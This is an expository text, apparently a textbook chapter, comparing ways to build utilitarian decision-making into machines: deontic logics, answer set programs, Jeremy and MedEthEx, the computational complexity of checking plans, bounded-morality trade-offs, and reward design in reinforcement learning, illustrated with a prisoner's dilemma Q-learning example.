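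| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total if helpfulness is good | Total if respecting the right to life is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the doctor values helpfulness, a cure counts in a treatment's favour, a death counts against it, and a patient whose condition doesn't change doesn't count either way. Gamma has the highest total, so it is the only treatment the act-utilitarian rule permits. Berreby and colleagues then replace helpfulness with the right to life and keep the act-utilitarian rule the same. Under their rules, an event that involves people is good if it doesn't violate the right, so leaving a patient ill now counts as much in a treatment's favour as curing one. Alpha becomes the only permissible treatment, although it kills more people than it cures.

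Berreby and colleagues want to shift the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. Their program does take over the tracing and the adding. But the choice between Alpha and Gamma depends on whether a patient who stays ill counts as a good result, and the programmer still decides that.

### What an agent can rationally believe

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) turn to logic for a different reason. They argue that a machine can't learn what is right just by observing what people do or prefer, because facts alone never imply an "ought". For example, dishonesty isn't ethical just because few people are honest. In their view, ethical principles set the conditions an action must meet, and observation shows whether it meets them.

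They apply this to action plans, in which an agent treats some circumstances C as justifying an action A. Slightly simplified, their utilitarian condition is:

**◇ₐ ∀A′ ( E(C, A′) → u(C, A) ≥ u(C, A′) )**

Here u(C, A) is the total net expected utility of doing A in those circumstances. E(C, A′) means that another action A′ is available and passes two further ethical tests. ∀A′ means "for every action A′", and ◇ₐ means that agent *a* can rationally believe what follows. The formula therefore requires that the agent can rationally believe that A creates at least as much utility as any other ethical action it could take. This is second-order logic because "every" ranges over actions, which the formula treats as predicates, whereas first-order logic generalises only about individual things.

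One of the two further tests is whether the agent's reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them. Someone who steals a watch because it is easy fails this test, since shops would tighten security if everyone did the same. The other test is whether the action respects other people's autonomy, which murder plainly does not. A hospital robot that followed these principles would rule out killing a patient for organs before it compared any totals. An act utilitarian would include that option in the comparison, so the formula describes a utilitarian constrained by other principles.

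Kim and colleagues illustrate the utilitarian condition with a driver who wants to join a main road without waiting for a gap. In some parts of the world, other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere it could cause a crash, so waiting has the greater expected utility and the driver's plan fails the condition. Researchers can find out which case applies in a given place by asking people there what driving they consider acceptable.

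This encoding does more of the calculation outside the logic than HERA does, because *u* is a total that already includes everyone's welfare and all the probabilities. For Ana, Ben and Cai, the formula would compare the totals 11 and 10. The belief operator also makes the test easier to pass. If the evidence about Ana doesn't settle whether A or B produces more welfare, an agent might rationally believe either, and both actions could pass.

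### When the road may be blocked

Suppose a robot can take one of two actions, X or Y. X produces 10 units of total welfare if a road is open and 0 if it is blocked. Y produces 4 either way.

In Horty's logic, neither action dominates the other, because X is better if the road is open and Y is better if it is blocked. Both are therefore optimal, and the robot ought to bring about only what both guarantee, so it has no duty to do X and none to do Y. This would be true even if the chance of a blockage were one in a million, because, as Bartha notes, the framework cannot represent probabilities.

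A utilitarian who thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the road is open would choose X, because its expected welfare is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than 4. X remains the better choice as long as the chance is above 0.4.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logic that can express this reasoning, called Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic. It keeps Horty's tree and most of his definition of "ought", but it replaces dominance with a number for the quality of each action K:

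**Q(K) = Σ P(m′) × (quality of the best action available at m′)**

Here *m′* runs over the moments that might come next if the agent does K, and P(m′) is the probability of each. The calculation starts from the values of complete histories and works backwards. An agent ought to see to it that something is true if every action with the highest quality guarantees it.

For the robot, Q(X) is 7 and Q(Y) is 4, so it ought to do X. Because the logic can express claims about probability, it follows that the robot ought to make it at least 70% likely that people get the 10 units. It doesn't follow that the robot ought to see to it that people get them, because X can't guarantee that.

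The ordinary "ought" covers only the agent's present choice, even when that choice is judged by what it leads to. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, one action has a quality of 7.5, and the other leads to a further choice between options worth 7.0 and 6.8. The second action's quality is therefore 7.0, and the agent ought to take the first. If the better option were worth 10 instead of 7.0, the agent ought to take the second action. But it wouldn't follow that the agent ought to see to the result worth 10, because it might choose badly later. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a strategic "ought", which holds if every strategy that is optimal throughout guarantees the result. This suits the learning agents whose behaviour they want to check and correct, since such agents follow a policy over many steps.

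For those agents, the value of a history is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less. In the paper's main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, to reflect its running costs and the delay. These rewards don't account for the risk to children in a playground it might fly over. To protect them, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the drone a separate duty to avoid the playground with high probability, which they consider more transparent than adjusting the rewards. A utilitarian would have included the risk to the children in the sum. "Act utilitarian" in the logic's name therefore refers only to how the agent maximises its score, which can be any score its designers choose.

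Lindner and colleagues also use probabilities in HERA, but to represent uncertainty about what is valuable. In their example, a robot must either bake a cake, worth +1 or −1, or kill three people, worth +3 or −3. It starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination of cakes being good or bad and deaths being good or bad. It updates their probabilities when it detects people praising or condemning something. For each action, HERA adds up the probabilities of the models in which the action is permissible.

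This differs from calculating expected utility. When the robot sees someone praise a cake, it becomes 80% confident that cakes are good. The expected utility of baking rises to 0.6, while that of killing stays at 0, so a machine that maximised expected utility would now choose to bake. Yet HERA's confidence that baking is permissible on utilitarian grounds stays at 50%, because the larger stakes of killing determine the verdict in every model. That confidence rises to 80% only after the robot sees someone condemn a death.

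### Where the numbers come from

| Encoding | What people supply | What the system works out |
|---|---|---|
| Horty's logic | A value for each complete history | Which actions nothing dominates |
| HERA | Causal equations and a utility for each consequence | Which consequences hold, and which action has the largest total |
| Answer set program | Causal rules, numbers of people, and weights | What each action causes, and which has the largest total |
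| Kim and colleagues' formula | The expected utility of each action | Whether the agent can rationally believe that its action is best |
| Expected Act Utilitarian logic | A value for each history, and probabilities | Which action has the highest expected value |

All five systems encode a rule for choosing the best action and apply it. None can determine how well off Ana would be, or whether a point for her is worth the same as a point for Ben. HERA and the answer set program come closest to computing the whole sum, and both use ordinary arithmetic to do it. Lindner and colleagues add simple arithmetical expressions to HERA's logical language, and Berreby and colleagues use the built-in command `#sum` in their answer set program.

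These systems can do some of the prediction by following a chain of causes from an action to its results, but people have to describe the links. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, raises this as an important concern about HERA, because an agent that can't revise its own causal model will struggle when circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues hope that robots will eventually build such models from observation or conversation, in which case the predictions would depend on what the robots had learned.

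### What the logic adds

Writing the causes down separately has advantages. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, criticise programs that simply state that pulling a lever kills one person. They want designers to record that the lever moves the trolley and let the program derive who dies. Some programs instead compare the world before and after an action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots someone on the track before the trolley arrives, such a program attributes the death to whoever is at the lever.

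Blame matters less to a utilitarian, though, and can be misleading. Sarmiento and colleagues describe two factories that discharge waste into a lake at the same time. Either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water, so they count both factories as causes. Suppose a utilitarian machine runs one factory and can't influence the other. The village will lose its water whatever the machine does, so the loss lowers the total for every option equally and shouldn't affect the machine's choice. A program that counted the full harm against each action that caused it could shut down a useful factory without helping anyone.

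Logic can also help a machine explain its decisions. Dyoub and colleagues argue that people need reasons before they can justifiably trust a machine, even one whose good behaviour engineers have verified, and that people find logical rules easy to understand. HERA reports which conditions of a principle an action meets or violates, and a robot called IMMANUEL uses stored sentence patterns to turn these reports into speech. It can tell Mr Smith's carers that the doctrine of double effect forbids the lie because it uses a bad means to a good end, which is more informative than the verdict alone. The advantage is smaller for a utilitarian verdict, since an ordinary program can print the utilities it added up.

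The clearest gain is that one description of a case can serve several principles. HERA's version of the Pareto principle permits an option unless another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. These are its verdicts on taking the action in three cases, including the familiar one of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five:

| Principle | Divert the trolley | Throw the person overboard | Lie to Mr Smith |
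|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The utilitarian principle forbids inaction in all three cases, while the Pareto principle forbids it only in the boat case. Double effect permits throwing the biggest person overboard because, by HERA's definition, the throw doesn't cause his death, since he would have died anyway. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could act more confidently when its principles agree, and hesitate or ask people when they don't. Baniasadi and colleagues combine utilitarian and duty-based reasoning in a single logic.

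A machine meant to be purely utilitarian doesn't need most of this. In Berreby and colleagues' medical case, double effect forbids Gamma because 30 of the cures depend on organs from patients the treatment kills. The utilitarian verdict depends only on the numbers of cures and deaths, so it would be the same wherever the organs came from.

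## The case that calculation is enough, and what it costs

HERA and the answer set program both compute their totals with ordinary arithmetic. That suggests a simpler design that keeps the arithmetic and drops the logic. On this view, "the machine ought to do A" means only that A has the largest expected total welfare, so a program that has found the action with the largest total doesn't need to derive anything more.

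Deontic logic is most useful to an agent with several duties, because duties can clash and the agent may already have broken one. An agent with a single principle that ranks every option needs it much less. The case of Jones, the surgeon who ought to operate but doesn't, produces a contradiction in standard deontic logic. A program that calculates would accept that he isn't going to operate, then compare the welfare from telling the patient he will with the welfare from saying nothing, a comparison that could end in a tie but not a contradiction.

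### Jeremy's sums

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe how they built Jeremy, the program that adds up a user's estimates. Jeremy follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, which takes welfare to be pleasure minus displeasure. The user estimates each feeling and its likelihood by picking from a menu. Jeremy scores the feelings from 2 for "very pleasurable" to −2 for "very displeasurable", and the likelihoods as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies each feeling's score by its likelihood and adds up the results for each action. If several actions tie for the highest total, it shows them all.

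Suppose Dana and Eli are deciding how to spend an afternoon. Dana would very likely find a concert very pleasurable, but it is somewhat likely that Eli would find it somewhat unpleasant. Both would very likely find a walk somewhat pleasurable.

| | Dana | Eli | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Walk | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1.6 |

Jeremy recommends the walk. If Jeremy's designers had scored "very pleasurable" as 4, the concert would have won by 2.7 to 1.6, and any score above 2.625 would have been enough. The words "very pleasurable" don't determine whether the score should be 2 or 3, but every method that adds up welfare has to get a scale from somewhere.

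The likelihood menu has a similar weakness. Its lowest setting is 0.2, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of something very displeasurable counts as −0.4, which is 200 times too much. Engineers could fix this by letting users type in their own probabilities, without changing the addition.

Anderson and colleagues think that an ideal version of Jeremy might follow hedonistic act utilitarianism better than people do, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible action. They conclude that machines can follow the theory at least as well as humans "given the same data". That condition matters because the data are someone's guesses about how other people will feel.

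### Why Jeremy's makers left utilitarianism

Anderson and colleagues gave up on utilitarianism soon afterwards for ethical rather than computational reasons. They wanted a theory that was consistent, covered every dilemma, worked in practice and agreed with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought utilitarianism met all but the last of these requirements, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

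Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, so they set out to learn such a method from cases on which ethicists agree.

Their program MedEthEx deals only with whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores each option on three duties: avoiding harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy. This gives 18 possible cases. The program learned a principle from four of them and four counterexamples, which its makers produced by swapping the right and wrong answers. The principle covered all the remaining cases. To find it, the program used inductive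 logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A theorem prover then applies the rules to new cases.

In one of the training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, even though he will probably die of an infection without it. According to the ethicists, the right answer is to accept his decision. Accepting it scores −2 for avoiding harm and +2 for autonomy. Trying again to persuade him scores −1 for autonomy, and +2 for avoiding harm if it would probably save him. Adding these numbers gives 0 for accepting and 1 for trying again, so the wrong option scores higher. Giving autonomy more weight would fix this case, but Anderson and colleagues argue that no set of fixed weights can express all the ways duties relate to one another.

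So the same team used arithmetic while they were utilitarians and brought in logic when they gave up utilitarianism. Their objection is a reason to reject utilitarianism, but it isn't evidence that a machine needs logic to follow it.

### Any consistent ranking can become numbers

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, defends using numbers on more general grounds in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He considers preferences that are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them, and transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A utility function can express any such preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Hibbard argues that an agent whose preferences lack these properties can't choose a most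 preferred outcome. For instance, an agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no favourite.

This is easy to see with a finite number of outcomes, because we can rank them from worst to best and number them. Infinite sets can cause trouble, but Hibbard avoids it by restricting his definitions to finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe.

Hibbard adds that utility functions can also express rules and settle conflicts between them. If breaking a promise loses the machine 1 point and letting someone get hurt loses it 10, it will break a promise to prevent an injury. With only the rules "keep promises" and "prevent injuries", it would have no way to choose between them when they conflict. Somebody still has to decide how many points each violation loses.

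Hibbard calls this utilitarian ethics for AI, but a utility function in his sense needn't have anything to do with total welfare. A machine that ranks outcomes only by how the worst-off person fares also has complete and transitive preferences. For Ana, Ben and Cai, its utility function would rate each action by its lowest individual score, giving A a 1 and B a 3, so it would choose B. A strict Kantian's ranking of outcomes could have a utility function as well. The argument shows that a machine can represent any consistent ranking, including the utilitarian one, using numbers instead of deontic formulas, but it gives no reason to add up welfare.

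### Robots that act on a score

Jeremy only gives advice, but in 2005 Cloos proposed the Utilibot, an autonomous mobile robot based on utilitarianism. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, list the Utilibot among systems that use probabilistic reasoning and Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process gives the probability of each next state after each action, along with a reward. With such a model, a robot can calculate the expected results that Jeremy's users had to estimate.

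Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested a utilitarian agent in a simulated rescue. A vehicle moves around a grid of 20 by 20 cells that contains five victims, several hazard zones and a safe haven. The user orders the vehicle to rescue one particular victim. Each victim has a deadline of 45 time units, and the vehicle can carry two people at once. On the way, the utilitarian agent will turn aside for another victim within five cells if picking that person up raises this score:

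**U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time**

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran this agent and four others on 1,000 random scenarios. When hazard zones slowed the vehicle, the utilitarian agent rescued far more people than an agent that only followed orders, but it reached its assigned victim less often than any other agent. The most successful agent, Dutiful, avoids hazard zones and makes at most one detour, and only when it can still reach its assigned victim in time. It completed 81% of its assigned rescues and saved more people on average than the utilitarian agent did.

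The agent with a promise to keep did better at saving lives than the one built to save lives because the utilitarian agent calculates only as far as the next pickup. Suppose the vehicle is on its way to John when it detects Sheila five ordinary steps away. Picking her up adds 50 points for carrying her and subtracts 5 for time, so the score rises by 45 and the agent turns aside. If John's deadline then passes while the vehicle is returning to its route, his death subtracts 100 points. But he is still alive when the vehicle picks up Sheila, so the calculation leaves out his death, along with anyone else the vehicle could have saved by going to John first.

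The experiment is therefore evidence against looking only one step ahead, not against utilitarianism. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues make nearly the same point when they write that "maximizing immediate utility alone" doesn't necessarily produce the best results overall. An agent that maximised its score over whole missions would take Dutiful's route whenever that saved more people. The designers also barred the utilitarian agent from stopping for victims inside hazard zones, a restriction that doesn't follow from the score.

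### Is arithmetic a kind of logic?

If Jeremy counts as doing logic because any computation can be recast as a deduction, then so do all these programs. Jeremy can be recast in first-order logic with one formula that describes the computer's memory at the start and others that state how each instruction changes it. A theorem prover can then derive what the memory contains after each step, until the walk's total appears as 1.6.

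This is true, and logicists themselves point it out, but the simulation also works in the other direction. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) states the general principle that any general-purpose computing system can simulate the computations of any other. A theorem prover is a program that runs on a processor built to manipulate numbers. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as whole numbers, which turns checking a proof into arithmetic. If Jeremy is really doing logic, then a theorem prover is really doing arithmetic, and "only arithmetic will do" is as true as "only logic will do". In this broad sense both claims are correct, but neither gives an engineer a reason to prefer one design to another.

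In a narrower sense, a machine uses logic if it stores its principles as formulas and derives its verdicts from them. Under this definition, the claim that only logic will do excludes some methods, but it is false as a claim about what is possible. Jeremy has no formula for "ought" and no rules of inference, yet it picks the action that utilitarianism requires, given its user's numbers. People have to describe each case to it in advance, but they also had to do this for the theorem prover in the intensive-care example.

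### How the options multiply

A more practical worry is that calculation may take far too much computing, although choosing a single action takes little. Stenseke shows that if a machine already knows how good each outcome is, it needs to look at each action only once. If it also has to add up several values for each action, the work is the number of actions times the number of values. With a thousand actions and a value for each of a million people, that is a billion additions, which a modern computer can do in about a second.

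Choosing between plans is harder, because the number of possible plans grows so quickly with the number of actions. A machine that can take four different actions, each at most once and in any order, has 64 possible plans. With ten actions it has nearly ten million. With twenty it has about 6.6 billion billion, and a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to check them all. The machine can't avoid this by adding up the values of the separate actions, because one action can change what another achieves. For example, either of two drugs might help a patient, but giving both might kill the patient.

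Computer scientists describe this kind of growth by sorting problems into classes.

| Term | What it means for an input of size *n* |
|---|---|
| Linear time | The number of steps grows in proportion to *n* |
| P (polynomial time) | The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ |
| NP | If the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time |
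| co-NP | If the answer is no, there is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation takes |
| EXPTIME | The number of steps may grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ does |
| Undecidable | No program gives the right answer for every input |

A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for problems that are complete for NP, co-NP or PSPACE. These labels describe the worst case, so many individual instances of a hard problem may be easy.

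### Checking whether a plan is the best

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, worked out how hard it is to check a finished plan against various ethical principles. Two of the three had also worked on HERA, which judges single actions. They turned to whole plans because judging each step separately would forbid a utilitarian from accepting a small loss now for a large gain later.

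In their models, actions change facts, and some events happen on their own, such as a trolley moving along its track. Each action and fact has a number for how good or bad it is. In the trolley case, the five people together count 5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the person on the side track counts 1 or −1. Pulling the lever gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives −5 + 1 = −4, so a utilitarian must pull it. The total covers only the facts that hold at the end. Pain that a plan causes and then relieves doesn't count unless the modeller adds a fact to record it, and a utilitarian would need many such facts.

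| Principle | Question about the plan | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Is any action in it bad in itself? | Linear time |
| Do no harm | Would leaving out some of its actions have avoided a harm? | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Is any harm a means to the goal? (plus four easier tests) | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | Could any other plan have avoided a harm? | PSPACE-complete |
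| Utilitarianism | Could any other plan have reached a higher total? | PSPACE-complete |

The proof for utilitarianism takes any planning puzzle and adds two prizes, each worth 1 point. The agent can collect the first prize immediately, but the second only after solving the puzzle. The plan "collect the first prize and stop" scores 1. It is permissible exactly when the puzzle has no solution, because otherwise the agent could score 2. A fast method for checking even this one-step plan would therefore determine whether any given planning puzzle has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

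This proof uses no arithmetic beyond 1 + 1. The question is hard because the phrase "any other plan" requires the checker to know what all the alternatives could achieve. Lindner and colleagues' version of Asimov's law, under which a robot must neither cause harm nor fail to prevent it, is just as hard even though it involves no addition.

The result concerns the question itself, so it applies to any method a machine uses to answer it. A theorem prover that had to show that no other plan produces more welfare would face the same difficulty as a program that adds up welfare. HERA avoids this difficulty because its designers give it a short list of actions. A deontological checker avoids it in a similar way, because someone has already marked each action as good, bad or neutral, and the checker only has to read the marks.

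### A result that points the other way

Reynolds (2005) had earlier reached a different conclusion in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*. He defined what an action must satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analysed how long it takes to check whether it does. He found consequentialism and deontology equally hard to check, and hedonism easier. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, he found that the two harder theories need exponential time in the worst case.

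Stenseke and Balkenius take the conflict as a sign that researchers understand the subject poorly. The most likely explanation is that the deontologist has a different task in each analysis. Reading a mark of "bad" on an action takes one step, but working out whether the action deserves that mark can take far more, for instance if the machine has to predict what would happen if everyone did the same. Stenseke supports this reading when he argues that following rules takes little computation only once someone has gathered the vast knowledge needed to write them. He thinks any comparison of the two theories depends on exactly what one takes them to require.

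### What logic costs

Logic also has costs of its own. Stenseke's survey collects results on how hard it is to reason in various logics:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a formula of simple propositional logic can be true | NP-complete |
| Deciding whether a formula is valid in several standard logics of necessity and possibility | PSPACE-complete |
| Deciding whether a formula can be true in a logic of what programs do | EXPTIME-complete |
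| Deciding whether a first-order formula is valid | Undecidable |
| Deciding whether a formula can be true in a fragment of stit logic on which deontic versions build | Undecidable |

The last line concerns the family of logics that includes Horty's, but there are easier options. Checking a formula of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, against one fully specified model takes only linear time, although a model that covers every possible future could be enormous. Stenseke also describes a deontic logic that runs in polynomial time, but its formulas can express very little.

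Undecidability is a problem for a robot that may act only on proof. In first-order logic, a prover will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, it may search forever, and no general method can tell the robot whether a proof exists. Its designers have to set a time limit, after which the robot hands the problem to people, as in Bringsjord and colleagues' plan. Such a robot might fail to act on a good option because it ran out of time to find the proof.

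Prediction also takes a lot of computation, and a utilitarian machine needs it whether it calculates the right action or derives it by logic. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Working out the exact probability of an event in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is getting a guaranteed approximation. If a machine can observe only part of its surroundings and must plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", and he applies this to every kind of machine, including those that follow rules or learn from experience.

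Such machines can still be useful. Stenseke notes that small problems stay manageable whatever their complexity class, and that engineers verify programs with the logic in the table's third line even though it is EXPTIME-complete. Someone who accepts that provers work well enough in practice can't consistently dismiss machines that calculate because of their worst-case complexity.

### Rules as stored calculations

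A utilitarian machine can save a lot of work by storing its results. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this with three small programs in a simulated world of ten situations. Each situation offered several actions, each with a fixed value between −40 and +40. The programs started without these values.

The first program tried every action, then compared all the recorded values each time it had to choose. The second accepted the first action it found with a positive value. The third also tried every action, but then stored the best one in a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". Over 300 decisions, the first and third programs both settled on the best available results, but the third used a twentieth of the first's computing steps. The second was also much faster than the first, but its results were only satisfactory.

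The stored rules look like deontology, but the program stored them because of their consequences. This is an example of the textbook's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In the simulation, the same ten situations kept recurring and their values never changed. Real life is not so stable, and if the world changes, an old rule can keep producing bad results until someone recalculates it. The programs also learned by trying every action once, including those worth −40, and Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this only where no action would be devastating.

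### Counting more people or looking further ahead

If a machine can't calculate everything, its designers have to decide what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this choice with two quantities. Breadth, *b*, is the number of individuals or groups the machine tells apart plus the number of connections between them. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead it looks. In their model, the cost of a decision is:

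**Cost = αb + βbHᵖ**

The first term is the computation needed to represent everyone, and the second is the computation needed to work out what happens to them. α and β are constants, and *p*, which is at least 1, sets how fast the work grows with each further step. With a fixed amount of computation, a machine that counts more people can't look as far ahead. If *p* is 1 and the amount of computation is large, doubling the number of people roughly halves how far ahead the machine can look.

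Kanwal and colleagues place act utilitarianism at the broad end, with moderate depth. They expect it to be efficient when people affect one another only weakly, because the machine can then add up their welfare almost separately. It requires more computation when one person's situation depends heavily on other people's.

In their worked example of what can go wrong, a social media platform has two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two sides. The platform can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. The welfare measure falls as polarisation and disagreement between neighbours rise, so all the scores are negative and a score closer to zero is better.

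| Steps the planner looks ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, because the resentment this causes takes time to do damage. This mistake loses it about 0.32. A planner that looks ten steps ahead makes the right long-run choice and leaves the connector alone. Even a planner with unlimited foresight sanctions the connector if it saves effort by grouping the connector with the extremists, because it must treat all three alike.

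Kanwal and colleagues invented these numbers to illustrate the model, so they don't measure how often real machines would go wrong. The formula also understates the computation needed, because it leaves out the search through alternative plans, which made Lindner and colleagues' problem so hard.

### Settling for a good approximation

A utilitarian can reply that a machine doesn't have to find the best action, because the time it spends searching also affects welfare. A self-driving ambulance that spends ten minutes finding the perfect route may do less good than one that immediately takes a decent route. So by utilitarian standards, the machine should stop calculating when further delay would lose more welfare than a better choice would gain.

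Some approximation methods come with a guarantee, such as a proof that the result is never worse than half the best possible. If the best plan would save 100 lives, a method with this guarantee may return one that saves 50. Stenseke points out that some problems are hard even to approximate, and that where a guarantee is available, someone still has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable.

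Approximation also weakens what a machine can prove about its choice. It might show that no plan it examined does better, or that its plan comes within some margin of the best, but it can't show that the plan is the one utilitarianism requires. A logical machine that runs out of time has the same limitation, because its proof can cover only the options that it or its designers considered.

Even when a program is guaranteed to come close to the best total, its choice of action can make a large difference to one person. For Ana, Ben and Cai, action A totals 11 and action B totals 10. A program guaranteed to come within 10% of the best total could return either, although Ana gets 9 under A and only 3 under B.

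## Writing welfare into a reward or fitness function

A program that compares plans when a choice comes up has to search while people wait. Designers can do most of the searching earlier by running a procedure that looks for high-scoring behaviour and installing the result. The score is the utilitarian part of such a system, so how utilitarian its behaviour is depends heavily on what the designers put into the score and what the procedure learns from it.

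### How reward changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes what state it is in, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and arrives in a new state. Learning means changing the policy so that the long-run total of these rewards goes up. One simple method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. After every step, the agent corrects one entry:

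**Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]**

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the value of the best action in the new state. The square brackets contain the gap between this new evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another at random in case its estimate for that action is too low.

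Nothing in this rule mentions people. As Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, point out, a reward that covers all of humanity gives utilitarianism, while one that covers a single individual gives egoism. To make the learner utilitarian, its designers set each reward equal to everyone's welfare at that step. The agent then tries to maximise the expected value of:

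**Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ uᵢ(sₜ)**

The inner sum runs over individuals, as in the utilitarian formula, and the outer sum runs over time. The discount on the outer sum is harder to reconcile with counting everyone equally. If γ is 0.9, welfare ten steps away gets about 35% of the weight of present welfare, and welfare fifty steps away gets about 0.5%. A utilitarian would want γ very close to 1, or a task with a fixed end, which needs no discount.

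Learning can also come with a proof. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho cite a 1992 theorem that Q-learning's estimates converge on the correct values if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, the learning rates follow a suitable schedule, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. No real agent can meet that last condition. The theorem also assumes that the world's rules stay fixed, which fails when other agents are learning too. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho call the resulting policy an "objective ethic", but it is correct only for the reward in use, and that reward could be cruel.

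### The prisoner's dilemma with two different rewards

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without consulting the other. In this version, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 4 (total 4) |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 (total 4) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

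If the other player cooperates, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should defect, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If the other player defects, it should still defect, because it gets 1 instead of 0. If payoffs measure welfare on a common scale, a utilitarian should cooperate in both cases, because the players' total payoff is 6 instead of 4 in the first and 4 instead of 2 in the second.

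The same Q-learning rule leads to both conclusions. Suppose the other player always cooperates, the estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5. The agent ignores future rewards and tries each action three times.

| Reward | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 | 2, 3, 3.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | 3, 4.5, 5.25 | 2, 3, 3.5 |

Rewarding the learner for both players' points instead of only its own doubles the reward for cooperating, because the other player also gets 3 points. The reward for defecting stays the same, because the other player gets nothing. Designers can turn a selfish learner into a utilitarian one by changing only what they use for *r*.

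### Roff's argument that the method is already utilitarian

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning needs no change to be utilitarian, because it already "smuggles in" a crude act utilitarianism with pleasure as the good. In her account, a utilitarian judges an act by how much good it will lead to and recognises the good by a non-moral signal such as pleasure, just as a reinforcement learner judges an action by the value it will lead to and recognises value by its reward. Both try to get as much as they can in the long run. She concludes that engineers who adopt the mathematics have "silently committed" themselves to a moral theory they might reject if asked.

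A reward maximiser does resemble a utilitarian, but it also resembles an egoist, who judges acts by their consequences and maximises a single quantity, their own good. A reward, like one of Hibbard's utility functions, need not add up everyone's welfare. Roff imagines someone who jumps a queue because it will bring her more pleasure, and notes that there would be bedlam if everyone did this. But this person is reasoning as an egoist, because a utilitarian would count the annoyance of the people behind her from the start.

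Roff expects the reply that "utility" means different things in mathematics and ethics. She answers that the mathematical notion descends from Bentham, by way of economics and game theory. She may be right about the history, but that doesn't mean a learner's reward includes anyone else's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that maximises its own payoff ends up defecting, which is wrong by utilitarian standards.

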